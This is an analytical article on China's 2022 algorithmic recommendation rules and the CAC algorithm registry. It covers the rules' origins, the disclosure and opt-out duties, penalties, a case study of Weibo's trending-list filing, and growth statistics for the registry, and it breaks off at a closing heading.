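# China's algorithm registry and recommendation opt-out rules as a test of enforceable transparency

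## What the 2022 rules require and why they were written

Since 1 March 2022, any company that uses algorithms to recommend, rank or filter information for internet users in mainland China has had to follow the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定, "the Provisions"). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition and consumer protection. The CAC coordinates enforcement. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classes the Provisions as a departmental rule, which ranks below laws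 passed by the legislature. They remain current, and *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI regulation, treats them as the starting point.

Under the Provisions, many services must file details of their algorithms with the CAC, which issues a filing number and publishes part of each filing in an online algorithm registry. Users must also be able to stop an app from choosing content based on their personal characteristics.

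Transparency is enforceable when someone can check whether a company's disclosures are true and the company faces consequences for breaching its duty to disclose. The duty does little if either condition is missing. Whether a rule meets this standard depends on who receives the information, who verifies it, and what happens after a breach.

### How a personalised feed works

An app such as Toutiao, a Chinese news aggregator, holds far more items than anyone could scroll through, so its feed picks the next few. The app starts by recording behaviour. In *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), the CAC's first list of filed algorithms, NetEase News describes choosing notifications from a reader's past clicks and matched user tags, and the news app Yidian Zixun names clicks and viewing time. A user tag is a label such as "football" or "new parent" that the software attaches to a profile. The system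 uses the profile to draw up a shortlist, and a statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to click on, finish or share each item. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose finishing a video counts 1 and sharing it counts 20. A video with a 60 percent chance of being finished and a 2 percent chance of being shared scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. It ranks above a video with an 80 percent chance of being finished and a 0.5 percent chance of being shared, which scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The app shows the highest-scoring items first, usually after some adjustment by rules or human editors, and uses the user's next tap in the next round.

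Without a user's profile, an app can still rank items by features that are the same for all users, such as popularity or age. The Provisions cover both kinds of ranking. Article 2 applies them to algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results or dispatch work, so software that assigns food orders to couriers may also be a "recommendation algorithm" in the legal sense.

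### From a news app to a national rule

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, follows the Provisions back to the reaction against Toutiao, a news app ByteDance launched in 2012. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the algorithm's sole goal was to match readers with what interested them, and that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief. Within weeks the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website ran three articles in three days against recommendation algorithms. Regulators summoned the company's managers, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

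Some of the complaints were ordinary ones about vulgar content, copyright and deceptive medical advertising. According to Sheehan, the deeper complaint was that Toutiao let software decide which stories to feature, when the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that decision. The China Story's *Arguing with Robots* gives an example that was awkward for the Party, in which a reader who wanted fewer articles praising Xi Jinping could click to remove them from the feed.

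In a December 2019 regulation, the CAC told platforms to use personalisation to promote "positive" content and to respect users' choices, without explaining what respecting those choices meant in practice. A year later, the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on its list of subjects for legislation. In early August 2021, Caixin's *Algorithms in the Crosshairs as Authorities Issue New Commentary Guidelines* (2021) reported that the Party's Publicity Department and other bodies wanted "comprehensive governance" of online recommendations to stop "erroneous content" from spreading.

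The CAC published its draft, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), on 27 August 2021. Three weeks later nine agencies, including the Propaganda Department, signed a broader policy statement, translated in DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). They gave themselves about three years to build a system of risk monitoring, security assessment and algorithm filing. The Guiding Opinions supplied the programme into which the final rules fitted, but they did not prompt the draft. Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) reported their release on 29 September, three days after the draft's comment period closed. The CAC adopted the final text on 16 November,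 the four agencies signed it on 31 December, and it became public on 4 January 2022.

The drafters tightened some duties and loosened others between the August draft and the December final version, which appears in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The maximum fine rose from 30,000 yuan to 100,000, and the fine clause, which had covered control over user tags, was extended to the option to turn off recommendations. The drafters also dropped a ban on discriminatory or biased user tags and weakened a right to an explanation. Under the draft, users who believed that an algorithm had seriously affected their interests could demand an explanation and a remedy. Under the final version, the provider must explain "according to the law" where there is such an effect, and the user's belief is no longer enough. The draft required providers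 to keep logs for at least six months, while the final version requires them to keep logs as the law requires.

### Information control and the other aims

According to Qilu Evening News' *不得利用算法实施影响网络舆论行为* (2022), the CAC's announcement cited algorithmic discrimination, charging loyal customers more, and designs that draw people into addictive use as reasons for the Provisions. The CAC said these practices challenged ideological security, social fairness and the rights of internet users.

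In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98 percent of food delivery, and of dispatch algorithms that cut delivery times so short that riders ran red lights. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry over it led to the clause on workers. The August draft already contained a shorter version of this clause, although Sheehan counts it among the later additions. The final version, Article 20, added an express mention of pay and rest. The August draft also barred improper competition and "self-preferencing" (a platform favouring its own products). When the market regulator joined as a signatory, the ban on anti-competitive conduct got its own article and the word "self-preferencing" was dropped.

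Critics outside China have mostly seen the rules as censorship. A typical example is the South China Morning Post's headline on the Guiding Opinions, *China draws up plan to bring algorithms under state control*. Sheehan makes the more careful judgement that control over how content spreads was the central goal, and that protections for users, workers and competitors were added along the way. The text supports this. Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations", and Article 11 has them present suitable content on front pages and in lists of trending searches. Promoting "socialist core values" was the last aim listed in the first article of the draft, but the final version moved it up to second place, ahead of national security. The strongest evidence is the test for who must file. A service has to file if it has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation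 capabilities", which the Provisions leave undefined, regardless of how many users it has or how much its algorithm might harm them. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary the Cyberspace Administration of China published in March 2022, justifies the filing duty by the risk such services pose to national security.

Still, censorship alone would not explain why the final text backed the off switch with fines, or why in 2026 the CAC was pressing platforms over order allocation, pricing and penalties for late deliveries, as Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reported. The off switch is compatible with both censorship and user protection, because it gives users a choice and returns those who take it to something nearer the common feed whose loss had worried the Party. Sheehan instead distinguishes between protecting citizens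 from companies, which the rules do, and protecting them from the state, which they do not. Under the disclosure duties, too, the state learns far more than the citizen does.

### What users, the public and the regulator receive

Article 16 requires a provider to tell users clearly that it uses algorithmic recommendation and to publish the service's "basic principles, purposes and motives, main operational mechanisms". The Guiding Opinions had gone further and referred to disclosing "optimization objectives" and "decision-making standards". For a feed, these would be what the model predicts and how the company weights those predictions. Article 16 does not require that much detail, so a platform can meet its wording with a few sentences about showing people content they may like.

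Article 17 requires providers to offer users either "a choice to not target their individual characteristics" or a "convenient option to switch off algorithmic recommendation services", and the provider decides which. The first option leaves the ranking system running without the user's profile. The second, read literally, is much more drastic, because "algorithmic recommendation" in Article 2 includes ranking and search filtering, and the provider must stop the service at once when the user switches it off. Few companies would choose that. In the Chinese text, as in the English, "convenient" applies only to the second option, so this sentence does not expressly require a provider that offers the first to make it easy to find. The article also does not specify the default setting. 解 and colleagues, advising companies in 2026, describe the duty simply as an option in the interface to turn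 off personalised recommendation.

The second paragraph of Article 17 requires services to let users choose or delete the tags used to target them. The August draft would have let users revise tags as well. Article 22 requires a convenient channel for complaints, with a stated procedure and time limits for an answer. When the Provisions took effect, related opt-outs already existed in other laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary from March 2022 in translation, nonetheless calls the new option a world first, but warns of difficulties in putting it into practice.

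Article 26 requires a provider that has filed to show its filing number prominently on its website or app and to link to the published information. The company drafts that information itself, since its filing includes the "content intended to be publicized". Article 30 lets any person or organisation report a violation, so an outsider can complain about a missing number or a missing opt-out switch, but has no means of comparing the published description with the system it describes.

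The regulator receives much more than the public. Under Article 24, a provider that meets the public-opinion test must submit its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. The filing is due within 10 working days after the provider begins offering the service, and the article does not require the provider to wait for an answer before launching.

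Under Article 25, if the materials are complete, the CAC or its provincial counterpart "shall" grant the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the filing. If they are incomplete, it refuses and gives its reasons. Completeness is the only test, so on this wording an official who doubted the self-assessment would still have to grant a complete filing. A company that used the full time allowed could run its algorithm for 40 working days, about eight weeks, before receiving a number, and the number would show only that the paperwork was in order. Chinese administrative law has many registers of this kind, including ones for construction projects and books. Sheehan notes that they are explicitly not licences, though regulators later treated chatbots more strictly.

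Articles 27 and 28 give regulators power to verify what providers file. Services that must file must also carry out a security assessment under separate state rules. The CAC, the police, and the telecommunications and market regulators may conduct their own assessments and inspections and set deadlines for correcting problems. Providers must keep network logs, cooperate, and supply technical and data support. But the Provisions set no schedule or minimum number of inspections. Article 29 requires inspectors to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, and regulators need not tell users what they find.

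### What a breach costs

Article 31, the main penalty clause, covers violations of Articles 7, 8, 9 (first paragraph), 10, 14, 16, 17, 22, 24 and 26. These articles contain every duty to users and the public described above, as well as the duty to file. DigiChina's English translation lists Article 16 twice, the second time after Article 17, but the official Chinese text, Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), lists it once, as does Digital Policy Alert's translation.

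For these breaches, the regulator first applies any statute or administrative regulation that already sets a penalty. If there is none, it issues a warning or a public criticism and orders the company to correct the breach by a deadline. It orders the company to suspend "information updates" and fines it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly US$1,500 to US$15,000) only if the company refuses or the circumstances are serious. A company that ignored the off-switch rule for a year might therefore avoid a fine by complying when told to.

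Article 32 covers other duties, including security assessments and cooperation with inspectors, and refers the regulator to other laws and rules. Under Article 33, if a company obtained its filing by hiding relevant facts or supplying false materials, the regulator cancels the filing and issues a warning or a public criticism. In serious cases, it also imposes the same suspension and range of fines. The text does not specify whether a service must close once its filing is cancelled.

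| Duty | Who receives the information | Who can verify it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the algorithm (Art. 16) | Users and the public | Anyone can see that an explanation exists; its accuracy takes an inspection | Art. 31 |
| Off switch and tag controls (Art. 17) | Users | Users can find the setting; its effect takes testing or internal data | Art. 31 |
| Complaints channel (Art. 22) | Users who complain | Those users | Art. 31 |
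| Filing number and link (Art. 26) | The public | Anyone | Art. 31 |
| Filing (Art. 24) | The regulator; the public sees an extract | The regulator, for completeness only | Art. 31 for not filing; Art. 33 for false materials |
| Security assessment (Art. 27) | Left to other state rules | The regulator | Art. 32, under other laws |
| Cooperation with inspections (Art. 28) | The regulator | Inspectors | Art. 32, under other laws |

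For a platform the size of ByteDance, a fine of 100,000 yuan is negligible. Suspending updates is a more serious penalty, since a news or video app that cannot add new items soon has little to offer. The state can also act outside the Provisions. The CAC blocked Toutiao downloads for three weeks almost four years before the Provisions took effect, and it needed no algorithm registry to do so.

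## One registry filing: Weibo's trending list

Sina Weibo, a microblogging platform similar to X, had more than 580 million monthly users in late 2024. Its trending list (热搜, "hot search") shows the 50 topics supposedly drawing the most attention. *Forecasting user engagement and competing cascades in social media diffusion* (2026) reports about 15,700 trending topics on an average day, and Weibo updates the list every minute. Appearing on the list brings a topic more readers, so entertainment agencies, advertisers and officials have reasons to care how Weibo chooses the topics.

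On 12 August 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert, the CAC published its first batch of 30 filed algorithms. Weibo's trending list algorithm was number seven. It is a good entry to trace from the company's form to the public page because its calculation is simple and two researchers had already tracked how the list behaved.

### What the public can read

The CAC's first list is a table with one row per algorithm. Weibo's row contains the algorithm's name, its category (ranking and selection), the operating company, the products that use it, a 21-digit filing number and one sentence on its purpose. According to that sentence, Weibo selects hot content and ranks it using data on what users search for, discuss and pass on.

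The company's plain-language text, the public disclosure content (公示内容), is on a separate page. Under the Guangzhou city government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, this text should cover the algorithm's basic principles, operating mechanism, application scenarios and purpose. Sheehan and Du (2022) quote Weibo's version in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. It describes adding "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity" and multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du accept that this may be accurate, but point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed it.

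Weibo had in any case published the formula a year earlier. It did so on 23 August 2021, in reply to users who suspected that places on the list were for sale. Cui and Kertész (2022), in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, write it as:

H = (S + D + R) × I

H is the "hotness" of a topic. S is the volume of searches, D is the amount of posting and reposting, and R is the number of times users read posts on the topic. I is the interaction rate on the topic's search results page. The filing disclosed nothing about the formula that was not already in the 2021 statement.

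### Many systems fit the same words

Suppose topic A scores 50 for search, 30 for discussion and 20 for dissemination, while topic B scores 60, 40 and 30. (All numbers in this example are invented. Weibo shows a hotness figure for each topic but not its components.) The totals are 100 for A and 130 for B. If A's coefficient is 1.2 and B's is 0.9, the final scores are 120 and 117, so A ranks higher even though B has 30 percent more activity. Raising B's coefficient to 0.93 would bring its score to 120.9 and put it ahead of A. When final scores are this close, a small change in a coefficient can reverse the ranking, and Weibo's description includes neither the coefficient's value nor its range.

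The terms inside the bracket are just as open, because the words Weibo filed could describe either raw counts or scaled ones. If Weibo adds up raw counts, reads would probably outweigh the other two terms, since reading a post takes less effort than searching or writing. Say topic C has 200,000 searches, 50,000 posts and 10 million reads, and topic D has 2 million searches, 500,000 posts and 5 million reads. With a coefficient of 1 for both, C wins by 10.25 million to 7.5 million. But if Weibo divides each count by the highest figure any topic reached that day, here 2 million searches, 500,000 posts and 10 million reads, C scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.2 and D wins with 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

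The ranking also depends on the period over which Weibo counts. Counting the last ten minutes favours sudden news, and counting the last day favours stories that keep going. Weibo may also make corrections within the formula's terms. In an earlier study, *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Cui and Kertész described an index that also took into account the quality of the accounts doing the searching, to guard against faked popularity. The published formula has no term for account quality, though Weibo could apply it when calculating S.

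Finally, Weibo could calculate every score as described and then let staff change the resulting list. An editor might hold topic B at third place for two hours or remove topic A altogether. The filing would still describe the scores accurately, but it would not reliably explain which topics appear on the list or in what order.

### Signs of intervention

Weibo has acknowledged rules that the formula leaves out. *Weibo Denies Top 50 List Is Commercially Manipulated* (Zhang, 2021) reported that the company had begun to restrict controversial topics earlier that year. A single entertainment star or major negative news story could occupy only one place on the list. During public emergencies Weibo prioritised articles from official news outlets, and it blocked keywords linked to rumours that the authorities had confirmed as false. Cui and Kertész add that since 2021 the list has had an extra slot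 above rank 1, which Weibo often uses to promote "positive" content.

For their own evidence, they recorded the list every five minutes between 22 May and 29 September 2020, removed the advertisements, and counted how many different topics appeared at each rank. Few topics reach the top and many pass through the lower places, so the count should change smoothly from one rank to the next. Instead, it dropped sharply at ranks 8, 16, 28 and 33, as if someone had pinned topics there.

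To test that reading, Cui and Kertész ran a simple simulation of 500 items. At each step, the program picked an item at random, added one point to its score and sorted the items again. This produced a smooth curve. They then put a barrier at one rank, so that an item could displace the one there only by beating it by a set margin. The simulated curve now had a deep dip at that rank, much like the dips in Weibo's data.

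The topics' content suggested the same thing. International affairs, mostly international politics, made up a larger share of topics that stayed for more than two hours at ranks 8, 28 and 33 than at six comparison ranks. Most topics that left the list from rank 33 were also about international politics, including one on Britain suspending its extradition treaty with Hong Kong. New topics almost stopped appearing between midnight and 7 a.m., a much sharper drop than users' habits alone would produce.

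Cui and Kertész could not establish who was intervening or why. Outsiders with fake accounts can also distort a trending list, but they would find it hard to target four exact positions, so the platform is the more likely source. The data are also two years older than the filing, and Weibo has redesigned the list since, so the study cannot show that the filing was false when Weibo made it. It does show that a researcher with no access to the company could learn more about the ranking by watching the list than by reading the formula. This method relies on having one public list to record, so it would be much harder to use on a personalised feed, which shows each user something different.

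The recordings are missing one week because the CAC ordered Weibo to stop updating the list for seven days in June 2020. The order came after Weibo removed content about an alleged affair involving Jiang Fan, then a senior executive at Alibaba, which owns shares in Weibo. The regulator therefore punished a hidden intervention about two years before it published any filing, and it used the same kind of suspension that Article 31 now provides for.

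### What the CAC receives

The company gives the CAC much more information than the public sees. According to the Guangzhou guide, it first registers itself and can file an algorithm only after officials have checked its registration details. It submits four main documents: a letter of commitment, a statement on how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the security self-assessment and the proposed public text.

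The user manual that the CAC published for the registry in February 2022 gives the best view of the form itself. The Pekingnology newsletter article *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* goes through it field by field. Companies enter their monthly active users, how people reach the product, whether it requires real-name registration, and a description of each function in under 500 characters. For the algorithm, they give a version number, a launch date and a description of up to 200 characters. They also answer yes or no to whether the inputs include biometric data or identity information.

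*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) gives a fuller list, drawn from the manual and later templates. It includes controls over personalisation, measures to protect young people, and the identity document and proof of employment of a person responsible for the algorithm. The last requirement addresses part of the Party's old complaint about Toutiao, because officials now have a named person to contact.

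| Subject | What the public sees | What the CAC receives |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name | Licence, identity documents of the legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm, letter of commitment |
| Product | Name and platforms | Access routes, functions, monthly active users, personalisation controls, youth protection |
| Ranking method | The formula in words | Short description, algorithm logic, a section on "algorithm strategy" |
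| Training data | No field | Names and sources of data sets |
| Personal data | General references to user activity | Whether inputs include biometric or identity information |
| Risks | No field | Security self-assessment, a section on risks and prevention |

Sheehan and Du write that companies must list each open-source and self-built training data set and where its data came from. But Pekingnology, reading the same manual, reports that the section is optional and can be left entirely blank. If Pekingnology is right, companies can choose whether to fill in the most informative technical field on the form. This hardly matters for a list built on arithmetic, but it matters a lot for a feed that learns from user behaviour.

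Pi and colleagues note that companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. How many changes this rule covers depends on how precise the original description was. Weibo could redefine its interaction rate, and so reorder the list, without changing the formula it filed.

### Seven templates for the self-assessment

In 2022, Sheehan and Du could not tell whether the security self-assessment was cursory or thorough, or even how the CAC defined security. Pi and colleagues have since examined the CAC's templates, which come in seven versions, while the first batch of filings had five categories. The templates separate content filtering from information retrieval, and distinguish generative AI companies that serve the public from those that supply technology to other businesses.

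All seven templates require sections on risk mitigation and on protecting users' rights. The other sections vary with the type of algorithm:

| Template | Content ecosystem governance | Diversity safeguards | Decision evaluation | Model security | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Information retrieval | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
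| Ranking and selection | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Content filtering | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Scheduling and dispatch | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generative AI, technical support | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI, public service | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A company filing a personalised feed has to explain how it limits risks such as bias and manipulation and how it protects users' rights. It also has to describe its "content ecosystem governance", the CAC's term for promoting approved content and keeping harmful content out, and its diversity safeguards, which are measures against repeatedly showing people the same kind of thing. The ranking template, which fits Weibo's trending list, has the same sections.

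Some of the omissions are odd. The template for personalised feeds has no separate section on data security, even though these feeds rely on data about individuals. Companies have to evaluate the decisions of algorithms that assign orders to couriers, but not of those that choose which news half a billion people see first. Other parts of the form may cover some of this, since companies declare there whether they use biometric data.

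Sheehan and Du consider the model card the closest comparison to China's filings outside the country, apart from European law. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed model cards, which are short published documents that each describe a machine-learning model. They focus on how well the model performs, often comparing results for different groups of people, and address lay readers as well as experts. China's filings focus instead on security, and the CAC gives the public no role in judging bias.

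### Other companies' entries

Baidu's filing for its trending list, in the same batch, is at least as vague as Weibo's. Baidu states in its row that it ranks events by "event-related statistics" and user behaviour, but it doesn't name the kinds of behaviour, as Weibo does.

The public text for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, is much longer. Pekingnology's translation lists signals ByteDance collects, including clicks, viewing time, likes, shares and dislikes. The company says that a deep-learning model estimates how likely a user is to interact with an item, and that sorting, spreading out similar items and "intervention" then shape the final selection. It also describes an "interest exploration" mechanism, which adds a random item and some content from categories the user rarely watches to each round of recommendations.

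This is a fair outline of how a modern feed works. But ByteDance does not disclose the weight of each predicted action or the share of the feed that goes to exploration, so a reader cannot work out why one video ranks above another. The same filing number also covers Toutiao and the video app Xigua, so one description has to fit a news app and two video apps.

By April 2025, ByteDance was disclosing more publicly than it had in its registry filing. In 王小伟 (2025), *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明*, a *Securities Times* article, a Douyin engineer explained that the app hardly relies on labels for users or videos, and that neural networks directly estimate each user's likely reaction to each item. The article also quotes critics who saw some of the new disclosures as disguised publicity, because companies announced improvements without explaining their core rules or offering any outside check.

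Alibaba's entries look more like they follow a shared template. According to its row, the shopping app Taobao recommends goods based on a user's browsing and search history. The group's longer notices for the video site Youku (*优酷算法推荐服务公示*), the live-shopping app Diantao (*点淘算法原理及信息处理情况说明*) and the map app Amap (*高德算法原理说明*) repeat one another almost word for word. In all three, the company says it predicts the preferences of groups of users, feeds behaviour back to the model in real time and adds variety to stop similar content from clustering. The statement about variety probably draws on the diversity section of the self-assessment. Because the same description covers films, live shopping and restaurants on a map, readers learn very little about how any of the three apps makes recommendations.

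Delivery platforms filed the shortest descriptions, though their systems are among the most consequential. Meituan calculates an order's expected delivery time and matches it with a rider. Fengniao, the delivery service of its rival Ele.me, assigns orders to riders who have time to spare and are heading the right way. Despite the 2020 outcry over riders' delivery times, neither company explains in its filing how it sets deadlines or how much slack it allows.

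Tencent News states in its registry entry that it ranks the stories in its top news section "through intervention strategies" (通过干预策略). Tencent does not explain whether editors or automatic rules intervene, but it does disclose the intervention, which Weibo's formula omits. The CAC only had to check that the filings were complete, and it granted both.

### Did the state obtain source code?

When the first batch of filings appeared, much of the foreign coverage left the impression that Chinese technology companies had handed their algorithms to the government. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) raised the possibility that the filings would compromise corporate secrets, but noted that the public list contained no code and that its reporters did not know how much software the companies had shown regulators in private. Caixin's *China Peeks Behind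 the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022) said that the CAC "for now requires only basic information".

Sheehan and Du examined the claim that filing gives the state access to the code and concluded that it did not appear to. As far as the manual shows, the form consists of short text fields, drop-down menus, and uploads for the self-assessment and the public text, each limited to 20 megabytes. The manual has no screenshots of the "algorithm strategy" section or the section on risks and prevention. But Pi and colleagues, who also had the later templates, list data sources, model architecture and algorithm logic among the submissions, and no code. The evidence against the claim is strong, though not quite complete. Officials who wanted to see code would do better to use their inspection powers under Article 28.

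Weibo's code could show how it scales its counts and over what period, which would settle most of the ambiguities in the worked example, but it would not necessarily show when an employee overrode the result. Douyin's ranking depends heavily on numbers that its model has learned from user behaviour, which are separate from the code.

### Can the regulator use what it receives?

Sheehan and Du also question whether the CAC has staff who can understand the filings. They cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their systems to CAC officials. Pi and colleagues find the templates sophisticated but are unsure whether the authorities can verify what companies write in them. More staff would not fully solve the problem, because even the developers of a deep-learning system often cannot explain a particular recommendation. Weibo's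 formula is easier to check, and an official who had the numbers could do it with a spreadsheet.

In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a legal analysis of the filing duty, 刘 (2025) argues that the rules do not make clear what a filing must contain and lack a proper mechanism for public disclosure. In *从公共镜像到算法商品*, 吴 and 王 (2025) argue that the complex parameters behind trending lists create room for manipulation.

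Sheehan and Du argue that a thin first filing is still useful. Before the registry, officials did not know what information they lacked. Even an outline of each important algorithm shows them the gaps and gives them a basis for asking for more. Sheehan and Du compare this with China's early internet controls, which outsiders thought clumsy and futile but which tightened as officials learned.

Later developments give this some support. The CAC now has a separate template for each type of algorithm, and it has added its stricter chatbot requirements to the same system. But a longer form does not prove that anyone reads it critically, and no public evidence shows that the first 30 filings led the CAC to ask Weibo or anyone else more probing questions.

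The CAC could ask Weibo more specific questions about the trending list: how it calculates the interaction rate, how it scales the three counts, over what period it counts them, and who can override the ranking. It could also require a log of every override. Then it could pick a few hundred minutes at random, recalculate the list from Weibo's records, and compare the result with what users saw. Weibo would need to explain any difference not due to a logged override.

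Companies can reasonably object to publishing such details, because paid commenters would use them to push topics up the list. This objection is much weaker when the details go to a regulator that must keep trade secrets.

More precise answers would also make the Article 33 penalty for false filings easier to enforce. A formula that fits a dozen different systems is very hard to prove false, so a company that files one runs little risk. If Weibo had filed a specific definition of its coefficient and a statement that staff never reorder the list, inspectors could check both against how the list actually works. Whether they ever run such checks is unknown. Pi and colleagues could not observe what verification procedures officials follow in practice.

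## The registry as a whole: 5,822 entries

The CAC's first list of filings, in August 2022, had 30 entries, including Weibo's trending list. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries, from 3,787 companies and other organisations, as of November 2025. They found that few concern feeds or trending lists. Services that generate content such as text, images or speech made up 67.3 percent of entries, and filings by companies that supply generative technology to other businesses made up another 20.0 percent. The remaining entries, about 740, cover all the algorithms that recommend, rank, search, filter or dispatch, the kinds that had chiefly worried the drafters of the Provisions.

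Pi and colleagues worked from the short rows in the CAC's published lists. They counted the unique entries and sorted them by category, company and date of publication. They did not compare any entry with the product behind it or try to judge whether the registry works.

### How generative AI took over the registry

Article 2 of the Provisions already covered algorithms that generate content, but filings surged only from mid-2023, after a second set of rules took effect that January. These rules govern "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people. According to 解 and colleagues, both the company that offers such a service and the company that supplies the technology must file. A face-swapping app and the image model it runs on can therefore produce two entries. Pi and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase in filings to generative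 AI.

The generative share of entries, about 87 percent, is a poor measure of what people in China use, because each filing number counts as one entry whether it covers three large apps or a single feature. ByteDance has one number covering the feeds of Douyin, Toutiao and Xigua, while the Australian design company Canva has five for its generative tools.

### Trivium's study of the lists

The lists have been most useful to outsiders who treat them as data. For example, Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, collected all 3,739 generative tools on the CAC's lists up to April 2025 for *Seeking the next DeepSeek* (2025) and published the spreadsheet. It also added information that the CAC does not publish, including whether each company had ties to the state and which industry each tool served. Trivium looked up the state ties in state databases, and used DeepSeek's model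 to assign the industries before checking a sample of 500.

These patterns are visible only when the entries are read together. Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu accounted for nearly 80 percent of the tools. Beijing had 1,060, while Xinjiang had one. The CAC was adding 250 to 300 tools a month. About 22 percent came from organisations with some tie to the state, though Trivium's definition included private firms in which a state fund held a small stake. Only 13 foreign multinationals appeared, with 19 entries between them. Most had filed tools that support an existing business, such as IKEA's shopping assistant.

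Pi and colleagues' later count supports Trivium's estimate of growth. Trivium found 3,234 deep synthesis entries in April 2025, and Pi and colleagues' percentages imply about 5,080 generative entries seven months later. If both used the same list, as seems likely, it grew by about 260 entries a month.

The two studies differ much more on which companies file the most:

| | Pi and colleagues | Trivium China |
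|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | April 2025 |
| Entries counted | 5,822 | 3,739 |
| Feeds, rankings, search and dispatch | Included | Left out |
| Separate large-model list | Apparently left out | Included |
| Companies grouped by | Legal entity | Corporate group |
| Largest filer | Tencent (33) | Alibaba and Ant (66) |
| Tencent | 33 | 52 |
| ByteDance | 23 | 20 |
| Baidu | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3 |

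Alibaba ranks first in one study and is missing from the top five in the other. Its logistics arm Cainiao, shopping site Tmall, office app DingTalk and research institute all file under their own names, so working out how much one group controls requires ownership records from outside the registry.

By number of entries, the registry is hardly concentrated. Pi and colleagues found that 76 percent of the organisations had filed only once. The five largest filers (Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaobing, a chatbot company that began at Microsoft) had 105 entries between them, less than 2 percent of the total. But the public lists leave out the number of users, so outsiders cannot tell whether most people use only a few of these companies. The CAC could work this out, because it collects the number of monthly active users from each company.

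The registry also lists new companies early, but it doesn't show which ones matter. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before the model that made it famous, and nothing in the entry would have distinguished it from the others. Trivium found 971 tools with "large model" in their names or descriptions and suspected that most were lightly adapted copies of models such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. An official could ask a company which model it had started from, but the public list doesn't include that information.

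### Newer totals

The November 2025 figure appears to be the latest count of the algorithm list. More recent numbers exist for a separate list of generative AI services that have completed the large-model filing, the stricter procedure that public services go through before launch. Trivium added the two lists together and acknowledged that this probably counted some products twice, since one product can appear on both. It is safer to count the lists separately.

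The large-model list had passed 700 by the end of 2025, according to China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*. Growth was slow at first in 2026, with 48 new filings in January and February recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The same source lists 46 "registrations" (登记), a lighter procedure that local offices run for apps that call a model someone else has already filed.

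Both numbers then rose. The figures below come from 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the 20 November notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
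| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

New filings rose by about a tenth over these months, while registrations more than tripled. In 2025 Trivium predicted that Chinese companies would build fewer competing models and turn to applications built on the successful ones. The growth in registrations fits the predicted turn to applications, but the drop in model building has not happened yet, since companies were still filing more than 60 new services a month. Some of the increase in registrations may also reflect how quickly local offices process them.

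Beijing remains the centre of the industry. It had 325 completed large-model filings by 28 October, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). That was about a quarter of the national total, similar to the city's share of all generative tools in Trivium's figures from 18 months earlier.

### Who is missing, what is out of date and what is false

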